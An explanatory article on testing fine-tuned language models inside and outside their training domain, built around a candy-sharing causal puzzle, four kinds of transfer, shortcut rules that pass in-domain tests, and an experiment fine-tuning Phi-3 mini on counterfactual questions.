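# In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Evaluation of Fine-Tuning for Reasoning

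## What it means to test a fine-tuned model inside and outside its training domain

In-domain and out-of-domain evaluation are two ways of testing a language model after further training on a particular kind of problem. An in-domain test uses new problems of that kind, while an out-of-domain test uses problems of another kind. The results can differ a great deal. For example, a model may solve nearly every new in-domain problem but do no better than before on closely related problems outside the domain. This is a problem if the training was meant to improve the model's reasoning.

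### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjust the weights to make the correct token more probable. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of training datasets, credits this stage with the model's broad command of language and knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adjusts the weights again for a narrower purpose. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, distinguishes fine-tuning from putting instructions or examples into the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

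Research on reasoning repeatedly uses three fine-tuning methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce finished answers to questions; *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes this as imitation of a target response. Preference training shows the model two answers to the same question and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, distinguishes the methods by what they teach: form for SFT, taste for preference training, and judgement against a program, such as an exact-match check, for RLVR.

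A model can also write out reasoning steps before it answers, called a chain of thought. It uses all the text so far, including these steps, to produce each new token. Developers can elicit the steps with worked examples in the prompt or train the model to write them. Written reasoning complicates comparisons between training methods. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with RLVR. Their main SFT models answered directly and their RLVR models reasoned first, so any gap between the two reflects both the training method and the use of written reasoning. Written steps also don't establish whether a model is reasoning. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may simply be imitating the worked examples, unless it also succeeds on problems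 that need the steps in a new arrangement.

### Relationships, contexts and held-out data

Suppose an online shop delivers free when an order comes to at least £40 or the buyer is a member. A *relationship* is a rule that connects one thing to another, such as order size to free delivery. We can ask many questions about the same relationship, and the circumstances of each question are its *context*. If we ask whether delivery is free, a non-member spending £52 is one context and a member spending £17 is another.

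Hüyük and colleagues write the cause as X, the effect as Y and the context as U, with X = f_X(U) and Y = f_Y(X, U). In the shop example, U is the sum spent and whether the buyer is a member. X is true when the sum is at least £40, and Y (delivery is free) is true when X is true or the buyer is a member. The two functions stay fixed, so all differences between questions come from U.

Held-out data are data that developers keep out of training and use for testing. The term covers two different procedures. Developers may hold out contexts, for example by training on a thousand questions about free delivery and testing on two hundred other free-delivery questions. They can also hold out a relationship, by training on free delivery and testing on a rule that was not in the training data, such as which orders qualify for free gift wrapping.

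Holding out contexts is the older practice. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that for decades researchers required only that training and test data differ, and usually met this requirement by splitting one dataset at random. If the dataset consists of delivery questions, the test set will also consist of delivery questions. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) draws the same distinction, between generalising to new samples and generalising to new tasks. Hüyük and colleagues call a test "in-domain" only when the tested relationship was itself demonstrated in training, and they sort untrained relationships into four kinds of transfer according to how each connects to the trained ones.

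### Factual, interventional and counterfactual questions

You can ask different kinds of questions about even a single relationship. A *factual* question is about what happens in the circumstances as described. For example, does a non-member who spends £52 get free delivery? In this case, the answer is yes.

An *interventional* question is about what happens if someone sets one of the circumstances from outside. For example, if one customer in four is a member and the shop caps every order at £20, what share of deliveries will be free? Only members now qualify, so the answer is a quarter.

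A *counterfactual* question asks how something that happened would have turned out if one circumstance had been different. For example, if a £30 order arrived with free delivery, would delivery still have been free if the buyer had spent £20? A £30 order has free delivery only if the buyer is a member, so this buyer must be a member and the answer is certainly yes. The one-in-four figure isn't needed here. Lu and colleagues call the two steps abduction, which infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, and deduction, which changes one circumstance and applies the rule again.

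When a question states every circumstance, the model has nothing hidden to infer, so the interventional and counterfactual versions have the same answer. Hüyük and colleagues can therefore obtain counterfactual answers with interventional wording. They describe a full case, then tell the model to suppose that one condition is reversed "regardless" of the rest.

### Memorised pairs, rules and methods

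A model trained on free delivery may have stored *memorised pairs*, each consisting of a question and its answer. It may have learned a *relationship-specific rule* to say yes if the sum is at least 40 or the buyer is a member. Or it may have learned a *method that works for new relationships*, something like reading the conditions stated in the question, checking which of them the case meets, and combining the results as the wording requires.

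With whole-pound orders from £1 to £100 and two membership states, there are 200 possible contexts. Suppose a model is trained on 100 of them and tested on the rest. If it has only memorised the training pairs, it has to guess on every test question. Delivery is free in 161 of the 200 contexts, so a model that always answers "free" will be right about 80% of the time, and a test score means little without that baseline. A model that has learned either the rule or the method scores 100%. An ordinary test split therefore exposes pure memorisation, provided that the test contexts are new.

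The rule and the method give the same answer to every possible question about free delivery, so more of these questions cannot distinguish them. A question about something else can. For example, gift wrapping might be free when an order reaches £40 *and* the buyer asks before noon. A member who spends £52 and asks at three o'clock does not qualify. The method gives this answer, but applying the delivery rule to gift wrapping would wrongly make the member eligible.

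Hüyük and colleagues make this argument about fine-tuning for reasoning, though they phrase it as a choice between learning to reason and "still recalling" the demonstrations. "Recalling" here has to include applying the relationship-specific rule, which can pass an in-domain test, because word-for-word recall would fail on new contexts.

The same problem had appeared earlier in image recognition. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fitted the training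 data, so no test drawn from the same source could have revealed which one the network was using. The location rule is worse than the delivery rule, which is at least correct about deliveries, but testing only on data from the training source would not expose either.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an even smaller example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The task is to accept strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training set contains every string of up to four digits, a rule that accepts only "01" and "0011" makes no mistakes on it, but wrongly rejects "000111". This short list can also be simpler to encode than the general rule, and if it is, a learner that favours simple solutions will learn the list.

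However, a test outside the training domain doesn't always reveal what a model has learned. If a second shop gave free gift wrapping to members and to orders over £40, the delivery rule would still give the right answers. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found a similar problem in datasets that researchers had used as outside tests of question-answering models. The datasets differed vastly in how well they exposed shortcuts, and many shortcuts worked across several of them. An outside test is most useful when the rule the model might have learned would give different answers from the method one hopes it learned.

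### Distance from the training data

Tests can also be outside the training domain to different degrees. The table shows tests for a model trained on the free-delivery rule, each one step further from the training data than the last.

| What changes | Example question |
|---|---|
| Numbers | A non-member spends £63, a sum absent from the training data. Is delivery free? |
| Wording | Postage costs nothing once a basket reaches forty pounds, and members never pay it. Does this buyer pay postage? |
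| Relationship | Gift wrapping is free for orders of at least £40 if the buyer asks before noon. Is it free here? |
| Problem structure | Three discounts apply in turn. Given the final price, what is the smallest basket that could have produced it? |
| Field | Will a block of this density float in oil? |

The first two rows keep the demonstrated relationship and so count as in-domain; the other three do not. But performance can fall before a test crosses that line. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 64 programming-contest problems, then tested it at increasing distances from them. After SFT, the model solved 69% of the training problems. When it had to write the same solutions in C++ instead of Python, it solved 44%, up from 24% before fine-tuning. When the researchers kept the underlying task but changed the story around it, the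 model scored 29%, the same as before fine-tuning. On different problems of the same algorithmic type, it scored 18%, down from 24% before fine-tuning. A version trained by reinforcement learning to a similar level on the original problems (71%) kept more of its gain at every distance, scoring 63%, 43% and 32%. The more distant problems were also harder on average, so the comparison with the model before fine-tuning matters more than the raw drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a two-way split into inside and outside hides how far the learning reaches. With 64 problems, the exact percentages probably deserve less weight than the overall pattern of decline.

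No single measure captures how far a test problem is from the training domain. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) separates distance in task, length and format. Hupkes and colleagues list six types of generalisation, including recombining known parts, moving to another language and handling another subject area. There is no general answer to whether a much longer problem of a familiar kind is farther away than a short problem of a new kind, so the five rows above are a rough ordering.

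Pretraining also makes it hard to tell what is out of domain, because a question absent from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in some form in the pretraining data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that unfamiliar data are hard to define for pretrained models, and begins with a small model trained from scratch on children's stories. The researchers then added typing errors to the stories. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) adds that most problems can be broken into parts in many ways, some of which the model may have memorised. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning partly avoids this problem, because both versions had the same pretraining.

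### Where researchers draw the line

Many papers use "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" for inside and outside the training domain, but they disagree on where the boundary lies and can even draw it in opposite ways. Hüyük and colleagues train on multiplying two- to four-digit numbers and count five- to seven-digit numbers as in-domain, because the task is the same. They treat a new relationship as the real test. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, used RLVR to train a model to work backwards from the output of a small text-processing function to inputs that would produce it. They trained on eighteen functions, held out six, and call success on the six unseen functions in-distribution. Their out-of-distribution tests ask for more answers, use longer outputs, or switch to functions that change the length of the text.

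Pang and Wang report in-distribution accuracy of about 90% on a test that covers rules absent from the training data. This is stronger evidence of a transferable method than the same accuracy on new contexts alone. Their model still scored only 6% on the length-changing functions. On the harder tests, it often dropped the step-by-step derivation that had worked and tried combinations by brute force. Failure far from the training data therefore does not show that the model had learned only a rule for the training problems.

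Lu and colleagues call a test "within-level" when it uses the same kind of question as the training data (interventional, for example) but no causal model appears in both. Their in-domain test therefore also contains new relationships. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) defines the training domain very narrowly. Replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices makes the question out-of-distribution, and changes of this sort lowered accuracy. At the other extreme, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) trains on one set of mathematics problems, counts five other mathematics benchmarks as in-distribution, and tests out-of-domain performance on twelve tasks from science, planning and other areas. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also treats all of mathematics as in-domain.

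*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three kinds of chess positions. The "within-distribution" positions are openings that occur at least a thousand times in a database of master games. These positions were probably in the training data themselves, so success on them mostly indicates memory. The "near-distribution" positions follow ten random moves by each side, and the out-of-distribution positions come from scattering pieces over the board. The rules are identical in all three, so Hüyük and colleagues would call the whole range, from familiar to unfamiliar, new contexts of a single task.

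## Four kinds of transfer, and why in-domain success cannot stand in for them

No one expects training on one problem to improve a model on every other problem. If a model trained on delivery charges fails at chemistry, we can infer little about what it learned from its training. Hüyük and colleagues therefore ask only which untrained relationships a model should be able to handle, given the ones it was trained on. They sort these into four kinds of transfer and test them on a small puzzle about candy.

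### The candy puzzle

Anna, Bill, Cory and Dave are at a party where the host hands out candies. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4, and Bill if he gets at least 6. Cory is happy with 8 or more, and also whenever Anna and Bill both are. The same goes for Dave, except that he needs 10 or more. Each guest gets a whole number of candies from 1 to 12, with every number equally likely. In symbols, with N for the number of candies:

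- A = (N_A ≥ 4)
- B = (N_B ≥ 6)
- C = (A and B) or (N_C ≥ 8)
- D = (A and B) or (N_D ≥ 10)

Every question includes all of these rules in words, followed by the four amounts. The factual question is, for example, whether Dave is happy. The counterfactual question is whether Dave would be happy if one guest's actual state were reversed.

Suppose Anna gets 7 candies, Bill 3, Cory 2 and Dave 5. Dave is unhappy, because Bill is unhappy and Dave has too few candies of his own. If we assume that Anna is unhappy, Dave is still unhappy. If we assume instead that Bill is happy, Dave becomes happy, because Anna and Bill are now both happy. The two questions share a context, but the first is about the relationship Anna→Dave and the second is about Bill→Dave.

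### The formal problem

For a relationship X→Y, each context fixes three things: whether the cause X is actually present, what the effect Y would be with X present, and what it would be with X absent. In the example, Anna→Dave gives "present, no, no" and Bill→Dave gives "absent, yes, no". If we draw contexts at random from a distribution P, we get a distribution of these triples, which Hüyük and colleagues write as P_{X→Y}. They then state the problem of fine-tuning for reasoning as:

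maximise V[ℓ; P_{X→Y}], given ℓ₀, P and D = {P_{X₁→Y₁}, P_{X₂→Y₂}, …}

Here ℓ₀ is the model before fine-tuning, ℓ is the model afterwards, and V is a score for a model's answers about X→Y. The simplest V is the share of correct answers, but the experiment also scores whether a model's factual and counterfactual answers are consistent with each other. D is the set of demonstrated relationships. The problem is in-domain when D contains only X→Y, and it is a transfer problem when X→Y is not in D.

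In this statement, the contexts all come from the same P, so a transfer test on the four-guest puzzle only has to change the relationship. It needn't contain larger numbers or stranger wording than the training questions. V depends on the model's answers and not on how the model reached them, so in the in-domain case, any procedure that fits X→Y gets full marks.

### The four kinds

The kinds of transfer differ in which arrows the training data cover and which arrow the test covers. Deductive transfer comes in two versions.

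| Kind of transfer | Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause | X→Y | X→another effect |
| Common-effect | X→Y | another cause→Y |
| Inductive | A→B and B→C | A→C |
| Deductive, cause-based | A→B and A→C | B→C |
| Deductive, effect-based | A→C and B→C | A→B |

*Common-cause transfer* could mean training on Anna→Dave and testing on Anna→Cory. The assumption about Anna stays the same, as does its effect on whether Anna and Bill are both happy. But the model has to work out how that effect changes the outcome for Cory, which it was never trained to predict, so the factual and counterfactual questions are both new.

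In *common-effect transfer*, a model might be trained on Anna→Dave and tested on Bill→Dave. The factual question, "Is Dave happy?", is the same as in training because it involves no assumption about Anna or Bill. Only the counterfactual question is new. A model can therefore improve its average score just by getting better at the factual half, which is in effect still in-domain. Hüyük and colleagues interpret some of their own common-effect gains as better recall and not necessarily better reasoning.

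*Inductive transfer* needs a chain, so a second puzzle has three guests. Anna is happy with at least 5 candies, Bill if Anna is happy or he gets at least 7, and Cory if Bill is happy or he gets at least 9. The training data cover Anna→Bill and Bill→Cory, and the test covers Anna→Cory. Suppose Anna gets 8 candies, Bill 4 and Cory 6, and we assume counterfactually that Anna is unhappy. Bill has fewer than 7 candies, so he would be unhappy too. Cory has fewer than 9, so with Bill unhappy he would also be unhappy. The model was trained on both kinds of step, and the test requires it to combine them. In symbols, if setting Anna's state to a puts Bill in state b, then Cory's state with A = a is the same as his state with B = b.

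That recipe can fail if A also affects C directly. In another problem from the paper, adapted from a widely used set of school mathematics questions called GSM8K, Carla is downloading a file at 2 GB a minute. If the download takes 100 minutes or more, Windows forces a restart, which adds to the total time. The question is whether doubling the file size would make the download take longer than 120 minutes. If the file is 130 GB and a restart adds 10 minutes, the original download takes 65 minutes. Doubling the file size would cause a restart, but adding a restart to the *original* download would bring it to only 75 minutes. Chaining these two answers suggests that the doubled download would finish within 120 minutes. It would actually take 130 minutes plus the restart, or 140 in all, because a larger file takes longer to download whether or not Windows restarts.

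In *deductive transfer*, the training data cover the overall relationship and one of its links, and the model is tested on the other link. In the cause-based version, the two trained relationships share a cause. The model is trained on how Anna affects Bill and how Anna affects Cory, then tested on how Bill affects Cory. Whenever Bill is unhappy in the three-guest puzzle, assuming that Anna is happy makes him happy too, so the answer about Cory also shows how Bill being happy would affect Cory. The effect of Bill being unhappy is harder to observe, because if he has 7 or more candies, which happens half the time, he stays happy whatever we assume about Anna.

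In the effect-based version, the trained relationships, Anna→Cory and Bill→Cory, share an effect, and the test is Anna→Bill. If assuming that Anna is unhappy turns Cory from happy to unhappy, then Bill must have become unhappy too, because a happy Bill would have been enough to keep Cory happy. But in a third of contexts, Cory has 9 or more candies and is happy regardless, so Bill's state can't be inferred from his. The two versions of deduction therefore leave different gaps in what can be inferred, although both supply the overall relationship and one link.

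The names can mislead readers who know the terms from logic. "A leads to B, B leads to C, so A leads to C" is a deduction, but here it is called inductive transfer. Recovering one link from the overall effect and the other link is called deductive, though it is closer to solving for an unknown than to what logicians usually mean by deduction.

### A rule that works only for Anna and Dave

Return to the four-guest puzzle and consider a model trained only on Anna→Dave. The following rule answers every question of that kind correctly:

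- With no assumption, answer yes if Anna has at least 4 candies and Bill at least 6, or if Dave has at least 10.
- If the question assumes that someone is happy, answer yes if Bill has at least 6 or Dave has at least 10.
- If the question assumes that someone is unhappy, answer yes if Dave has at least 10.

This rule is an illustration, not a finding about any model. It is correct for all 20,736 possible distributions of candy, so no in-domain test could reveal a fault in it. Its answer also doesn't depend on *whom* the assumption concerns, which made no difference in training because the assumption always concerned Anna.

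Now use the same rule for Bill→Dave, a common-effect test. The factual question hasn't changed, so the rule makes no factual errors. For the counterfactual question there are two cases. If Bill is actually happy, the question assumes that he is unhappy, and Dave's own candies decide the matter, just as the rule has it. If Bill is actually unhappy, the question assumes that he is happy. The correct answer is then yes if Anna has at least 4 candies or Dave has at least 10. The rule looks at Bill's candies instead of Anna's, and Bill has too few. It therefore gives the wrong answer whenever Anna has at least 4 and Dave has fewer than 10:

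- Bill has 5 or fewer: 5/12
- Anna has at least 4 and Dave at most 9: 9/12 × 9/12 = 9/16
- Counterfactual errors: 5/12 × 9/16 = 15/64, or about 23.4%

The earlier example, with 7 candies for Anna, 3 for Bill and 5 for Dave, is one of these errors. If we assume that Bill is happy, Dave should be happy too, but the rule gives "no".

Anna→Cory, a common-cause test, goes worse if the rule still uses Dave's candies. Cory's candies satisfy his own condition 5/12 of the time and Dave's satisfy his 3/12 of the time. The two disagree with probability 5/12 × 9/12 + 7/12 × 3/12 = 11/24. On factual questions, the disagreement matters only if Anna and Bill are not both happy:

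- Anna and Bill not both happy: 1 − (9/12 × 7/12) = 9/16
- Factual errors: 9/16 × 11/24 = 33/128, or about 25.8%

On counterfactual questions, Anna is actually happy 3/4 of the time. The question then assumes that she isn't, so any disagreement produces an error. In the remaining quarter the question assumes that she is happy, and a disagreement matters only if Bill has 5 or fewer:

- Cases in which a disagreement matters: 3/4 + (1/4 × 5/12) = 41/48
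- Counterfactual errors: 41/48 × 11/24 = 451/1152, or about 39.1%

The rule still gets many answers right. On the Bill→Dave counterfactuals, it is correct 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.6% for always answering "no". Someone who saw only the 76.6% might conclude that the model had partly learned to reason about Bill, but the rule does not include the effect of assuming that Bill is happy.

The Bill→Dave rule is always wrong when Bill has 5 or fewer candies, Anna has at least 4 and Dave has at most 9, and it is always right otherwise. A model that used the right method but made random errors on 23.4% of questions would get the same score, with its errors spread across all the contexts, so the pattern of errors is probably more informative here than the total.

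### Why more in-domain questions don't help

As with free delivery, the alternative to this rule is the general method of reading the stated conditions and applying them to whatever the question assumes. A model using either one is certain to score perfectly on Anna→Dave, so a perfect score should not change our relative confidence in them.

On Bill→Dave, the method answers every counterfactual question correctly, while the rule answers each one correctly with probability 49/64. If we draw contexts independently, the rule gets ten in a row right about 7% of the time and twenty about 0.5% of the time. So twenty correct answers in a row about an untrained relationship are strong evidence against this rule.

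The argument doesn't show that any actual model has learned the rule. A pretrained model may already have some ability to read conditions, and strengthening that ability through fine-tuning may be easier than building a special procedure for Anna and Dave, but the in-domain score is equally compatible with the opposite claim. Inspecting the model's internals might settle the question.

An in-domain score is still a good check that the training worked at all. A model that does badly on Anna→Dave has apparently learned neither the rule nor the method reliably, so its failure on Bill→Dave would be hard to interpret.

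### When the demonstrations leave the answer open

Some transfer tests require something that the demonstrations don't determine. In a third version of the puzzle, Anna is again happy if she gets at least 5 candies, and Bill is happy if Anna is happy or he gets at least 7. But Cory now needs either 9 or more candies of his own or two happy friends, Anna and Bill. Anna therefore affects Cory directly as well as through Bill.

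In cause-based deduction with a direct effect, the training data cover Anna→Bill and Anna→Cory, and the test is Bill→Cory. Whenever Anna is happy in the training data, Bill is happy too, so "Anna and Bill are both happy" is true exactly when "Anna is happy" is true. The shorter rule "Cory is happy if Anna is happy or Cory has at least 9 candies" therefore fits every demonstration. It fails when a question assumes that Bill is unhappy while Anna is happy and Cory has at most 8 candies. Anna is happy in 8/12 of contexts and Cory has at most 8 candies in 8/12, so the shorter rule gets 4/9 of the Bill→Cory counterfactuals wrong.

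Hüyük and colleagues explain that Anna's direct effect on Cory can't be separated from her effect through Bill unless interventions on Bill are observed. In their experiment, this transfer was the hardest. Does the missing information excuse the failure?

If a learner has seen only amounts and outcomes, and two mechanisms fit all of them, choosing the wrong one is bad luck rather than bad reasoning. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* describes a benchmark closer to this situation. It generates an artificial causal world, turns it into text demonstrations, and fine-tunes models on these before testing them. The paper uses this design because it considers stories supplied within the question a poor match for how models acquire knowledge. Whether the training observations determine the answer matters a great deal in such a test.

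The candy puzzle is different because the question itself contains the sentence about Anna and Bill both being happy, so a person who had never seen a demonstration could answer correctly. If we excused failures because demonstrations were missing, we would also have to excuse far too many others. Answers about Dave contain no information about how many candies Cory needs, so a model trained on Anna→Dave can get Cory's threshold only by reading the number 8 in the question. Common-cause transfer on this puzzle makes sense as a test only if we expect the model to use the text.

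So the gap in the demonstrations explains how training might teach a bad habit, such as skipping the words "and Bill" because they never made a difference. But it doesn't support the claim that the model learned to apply the conditions it is given.

A model may fail to extract the rules even when the text states them. Hüyük and colleagues gave Phi-3 mini, the small Microsoft model they used for fine-tuning, the candy puzzle and its equations as an example, then asked it to write equations for three other problems. For a problem about breast cancer treatment, it defined several variables more than once, so the equations had no clear meaning. For one about faults on a power line, it gave correct equations for the six specific fault types but left out the two general categories they belong to, so the equations couldn't show what would happen if a general category changed. For Carla's download,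 it assumed that the restart would happen. This was an informal check with one response per problem, but it suggests that a small model can fail a transfer question because it misreads the rules, before it has to combine them.

### Shortcuts that also pass transfer tests

One objection is that a shortcut can also pass a transfer test. The delivery rule, for example, would pass at a second shop with matching conditions for gift wrapping.

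Such shortcuts are easy to construct for the candy puzzle. The *threshold-reading rule* changes the rule above (the *fixed rule*) by taking each guest's threshold from the text and using the candies of whichever guest the question asks about. It passes the common-cause test perfectly. The *partner rule* also takes into account who the assumption concerns, using Anna's candies if it concerns Bill and Bill's if it concerns Anna. It passes the common-effect test too. The table gives each rule's calculated error rate on counterfactual questions. The last column uses the three-guest chain in which Anna affects Cory only through Bill.

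| Procedure | Anna→Dave | Anna→Cory | Bill→Dave | Anna→Cory in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0% | 39.1% | 23.4% | not applicable (no Dave) |
| Threshold-reading rule | 0% | 0% | 23.4% | 33.3% |
| Partner rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Applying the conditions as stated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The partner rule fails on the chain because it has "both Anna and Bill" built in, while in the chain either Anna's happiness or Bill's own candies is enough. If Anna is actually happy and the question assumes she isn't, the rule misses the cases in which Bill has 7 candies of his own. If Anna is actually unhappy and the question assumes she is happy, Cory must be happy, but the rule gives "no" when neither Bill nor Cory has enough candies. The first case contributes 2/9 to the one-third error rate, and the second contributes 1/9.

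The objection is therefore correct about any single transfer test. But Anna→Cory rules out the fixed rule, Bill→Dave rules out the threshold-reading rule, and the chain rules out the partner rule. Together, different tests rule out more explanations than any one test, although one can always invent a more elaborate rule that passes them all.

Researchers can also look for tests on which the remaining explanations make opposite predictions. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this with a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. Models sometimes answered these correctly even with all written reasoning removed. They might have worked out the answer internally, or they might have memorized it from earlier exposure to the problem. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers paraphrased the questions and also made small changes to their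 meaning. A model that is reasoning should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when the question is only paraphrased. If the model is relying on memory, it should often repeat its old answer despite a small change in meaning, and a paraphrase may cause it to answer incorrectly.

The same approach would work on the candy puzzle. If the number of candies Dave needs were lowered from 10 to 7, the fixed rule, which has 10 built in, would get about 14% of the factual questions wrong (9/16 × 3/12). Paraphrasing the puzzle can expose memorised wording, but not a relationship-specific rule that works from the amounts alone, because the amounts stay the same.

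A shortcut rule can be extended until it becomes a description of the method. Suppose someone extends the partner rule to handle "or" as well as "and", then chains of any length, then any number of guests. We can't tell from behaviour on a finite set of tests exactly when the rule stops being a shortcut, and the answer depends partly on what one means by reasoning.

### Recombination and other definitions of reasoning

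Hüyük and colleagues hold that reasoning involves breaking a problem down into components and "synthesizing them in novel ways" to solve entirely new problems. In a causal graph, the components would be the individual arrows, and a model that understood each arrow could estimate any relationship made up of several. They add that learning one fixed problem from very few examples, however impressive, is not necessarily a sign of reasoning.

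By this definition, transfer is part of reasoning. Inductive transfer fits the definition most directly, since the model has to combine two relationships it learned in training. Common-cause transfer fits less neatly. In Anna→Cory, the model has to read a new condition and apply it to a familiar assumption, and whether this recombines anything learned in training depends on what counts as a component.

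Their paper also separates recall from causal reasoning by the kind of question, with recall limited to statistical correlations and reasoning dealing with interventions and counterfactuals. This second account can conflict with the first. The fixed rule answers every counterfactual question about Anna→Dave, so it counts as reasoning under the second account, but it recombines nothing and fails when the question is about Bill. Counterfactual questions make a test more demanding, but the test still needs relationships the model wasn't trained on.

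*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), which shares several authors with the candy study, makes the recombination idea more precise. It defines compositional causal reasoning as the ability to infer how causal measures combine and how causal quantities pass through a graph. One such measure is the average treatment effect, the average difference a cause makes to an outcome. This approach measures composition directly, by checking whether a model's estimates for the parts agree with its estimate for the whole. The researchers tested models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a mathematical word problem and found that errors increased with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

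Other researchers would judge reasoning by the process. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define it as a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in a question to those in its answer. They trace the idea to John Locke, who described the mind as searching for intermediate ideas when it can't compare two ideas directly. In their formal definition, it isn't enough for a system to move through several states; the states it has already reached must also determine each next step and when it stops. They distinguish reasoning from *memorisation*, which is near-exact retrieval of text seen before, and from *comprehension*, which relies on learned associations and can still work when the text is paraphrased.

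By this standard, even a perfect score on the candy puzzles might not demonstrate reasoning. The four-guest puzzle needs at most four comparisons and some "ands" and "ors", always arranged in the same way. A solver can stop early once it sees that Dave has 10 candies, but a fixed calculation also works. It isn't obvious where such a calculation fits in the scheme, because it is neither an association between words nor an adaptive search.

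The two groups agree that a model can answer familiar questions without reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need adaptive reasoning to solve the next question, but for the second, solving it can become something like muscle memory. They also count delayed generalisation to held-out data, known as grokking, as a form of comprehension, so they too don't treat good performance on new examples from the training task as sufficient for reasoning.

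Their remedy is to examine the steps a model writes down. These should be *valid*, meaning correct by the rules of the problem and consistent with one another, and *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what the model actually relied on. A simple check for faithfulness is to alter a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model writes "Bill is unhappy" and someone changes this to "Bill is happy", the conclusion about Dave should change in the contexts where Bill's state decides it. They accept that written reasoning is often not faithful, and treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve.

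Another dispute is whether reasoning requires an internal model of the world that can simulate what would happen. Nwadike and colleagues reply that requiring such a model confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs, since mathematics and logic puzzles can supply all their rules explicitly. The candy puzzle, for example, contains all the information needed to solve it, so it tests only what the language model does with that information.

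Transfer tests would still be needed even if the steps were checked. On the Anna→Dave question that assumes Anna is happy, the correct method and the fixed rule both check whether Bill has at least 6 candies and whether Dave has at least 10. A model using the fixed rule could write down both checks, depend on both for its answer, and pass the tests for validity and faithfulness on every such question. The error would first appear in the steps when the question assumed that Bill was happy and the model checked Bill's candies instead of Anna's.

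## An experiment that trained on one causal relationship and tested on others

The candy puzzle comes from an experiment in which Hüyük and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on some causal relationships and tested it on others. They first ran a simpler check, giving the model a rule for divisibility by six (the prime factors must include two and three) and asking whether each number from 1 to 100 is divisible by six, and whether it would be if three were one of its prime factors. The model made noticeably more mistakes on the second, counterfactual question. The main experiment tested whether fine-tuning could improve answers to counterfactual questions, and whether the improvement would extend to causal relationships outside the training data.

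### The model and the problems

The model was Phi-3 mini, which has 3.8 billion weights and had already had fine-tuning for following instructions. Besides the candy puzzle, it faced three applied problems:

- A healthcare problem assigns breast cancer patients to surgery or to therapy, meaning radiotherapy or chemotherapy. Two receptor tests sort patients into four types. The treatment depends on the type, on whether the tumour is larger than 1 cm and on whether the cancer involves the lymph nodes.
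- An engineering problem classifies faults on a power line by which of three measurements are close to zero.
- A mathematics problem is the one about Carla's download and the forced restart.

Every question states the rules in full and ends with a request to be as concise as possible. A counterfactual question might be whether a patient would have undergone surgery if her tumour had been smaller than 1 cm.

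The researchers drew 100 contexts for each demonstrated relationship, so training on two relationships used 200. They ran each experiment five times and collected ten answers to every test question. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, classified each answer as yes or no.

### Scoring two answers together

The *factual error rate* is the share of factual questions that the model answers wrongly, and the *counterfactual error rate* is the same for counterfactual questions. If Y is the true outcome, Y_X′ is the outcome with the cause reversed, and a hat marks the model's answer, then:

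- factual error rate = P(Ŷ ≠ Y)
- counterfactual error rate = P(Ŷ_X′ ≠ Y_X′)

The *average error rate* is the mean of the two. None of these rates shows whether the mistakes fall on the same contexts. Hüyük and colleagues illustrate the problem with three imaginary models that have the same average error rate. If that rate is 20%, for example:

- A "factually correct" model makes no factual mistakes and gets 40% of counterfactual questions wrong. Both answers are right in 60% of contexts.
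- A "uniformly correct" model gets 20% of each kind wrong, independently. Both answers are right in 64% of contexts.
- A "causally consistent" model gets both questions wrong in 20% of contexts and both right in the other 80%.

The difference matters because some judgements about a cause need both answers. A cause was *necessary* for an effect if both occurred and the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Suppose Anna gets 7 candies, Bill 8 and Dave 5. Anna and Dave are both happy, and Dave would be unhappy if Anna were unhappy, so her happiness was necessary for his. If Dave had 11 candies, he would be happy even if Anna were not, so her happiness would not be necessary. If Anna had only 2, she would be unhappy, and the question of necessity would not arise because the cause would be absent.

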